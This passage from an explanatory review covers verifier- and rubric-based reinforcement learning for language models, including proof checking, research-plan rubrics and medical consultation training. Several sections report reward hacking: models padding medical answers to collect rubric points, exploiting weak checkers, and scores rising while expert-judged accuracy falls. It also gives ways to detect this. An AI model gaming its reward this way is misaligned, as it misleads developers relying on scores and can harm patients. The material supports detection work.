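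5. New proofs from the improved model became training material for the next version of the checker.

The reward in step 4 favors honesty. A model that submits a fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately and 0 if it calls the proof perfect.

After step 3, the average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also helped to set the reward.

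In the last two rounds, the checkers labelled new proofs in place of the experts. Shao and colleagues generated many reports on each proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults listed in them. A proof with no confirmed fault counted as correct. They found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if every report missed a fault, the next checker could learn to miss it too.

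For the hardest problems, the finished model revised a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached the limit of 16 rounds. This is a strong defence against faults that the checker misses only some of the time. Even if each check missed a certain fault 90% of the time, a proof with that fault would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time.

Experts then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. On these problems, at least, there was little sign of faults that the checker always missed.

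In similar later work, *ProofVerifier* (2026) presents a framework for checking ordinary-language proofs at scale, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise a proof checker step by step. Gupta and Joshi describe a related method that rewards a model's most common answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine test sets, compared with 35.56 when the reward came from the true answers.

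### Rubric rewards in research and medicine

Rubrics make it possible to reward answers that have no single correct form. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. Another model extracted goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original model marked the plans. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained and original models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but they more often found the original model's plans clearer and more feasible. Nobody carried out the plans, so the marks reflect how promising the plans looked.

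Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations, using a rubric that covered diagnosis, treatment and communication and penalized safety failures. Clinicians who didn't know which system was which preferred the trained version in 87.6% of 97 cases, the largest such preference in medicine. In simulations with difficult patients, an automated grader judged 88% of its diagnoses accurate, up from 81%. The team says trials in real clinical practice are still needed.

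Training on other medical rubrics has made answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised Qwen3-4B's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. The rubric added up points, so the model could make up for missing the key decision by including extra advice, and its answers became four times as long. Grouping criteria and requiring the model to meet every criterion in a group raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the original 54.1. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so doctors might have judged the decline to be smaller.

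Some of the damage comes from the checker and some from the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by having three stronger models review the checker's verdicts. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share of newly credited rubric points that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

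But when the same reviewers compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, even over the model trained with the stronger checker. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that when physicians edited the rubrics, training worked better and the model exploited vague criteria less.

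### Signs that training is going wrong

The clearest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while expert-judged accuracy does not. To detect this, a developer can set aside some questions before training and have experts mark the model's answers from several stages of training, without telling them which stage each answer came from. Small samples will reveal only large changes. If experts mark 100 answers at each of two stages and about half are right, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. Using the same questions at both stages reduces this uncertainty.

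Between rounds of expert marking, a stronger checker from another family can give early warning that the model is learning to score well with the training checker rather than to answer well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Goel and colleagues compared the two checkers' scores every 20 training steps. A constant gap may only mean that one checker is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests this problem. They saw the scores diverge after about step 120 and used the model from step 100. A stronger checker is still a rough substitute for experts. In the same study, the majority verdict of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of only 0.30.

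Rapidly lengthening answers are also a reason to look more closely, as is a checker that accepts nearly every answer to hard questions. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another sign that doesn't require a second checker. They let the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak checkers, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the reviewers' marks, although the training reward kept rising.

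Reddy and Karmakar found that the scorer's average error on freshly tested programs was almost unrelated to the model's exploitation of the scorer (a rank correlation of 0.06). They had expected the error to reveal when this was happening.

A false acceptance rate measured before training also goes out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that had no answer key and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. When the warning signs appear, the developer can return to the last version that experts judged to be improving. The experts can then label a sample of that version's accepted answers, and the developer can correct the checker before resuming training.
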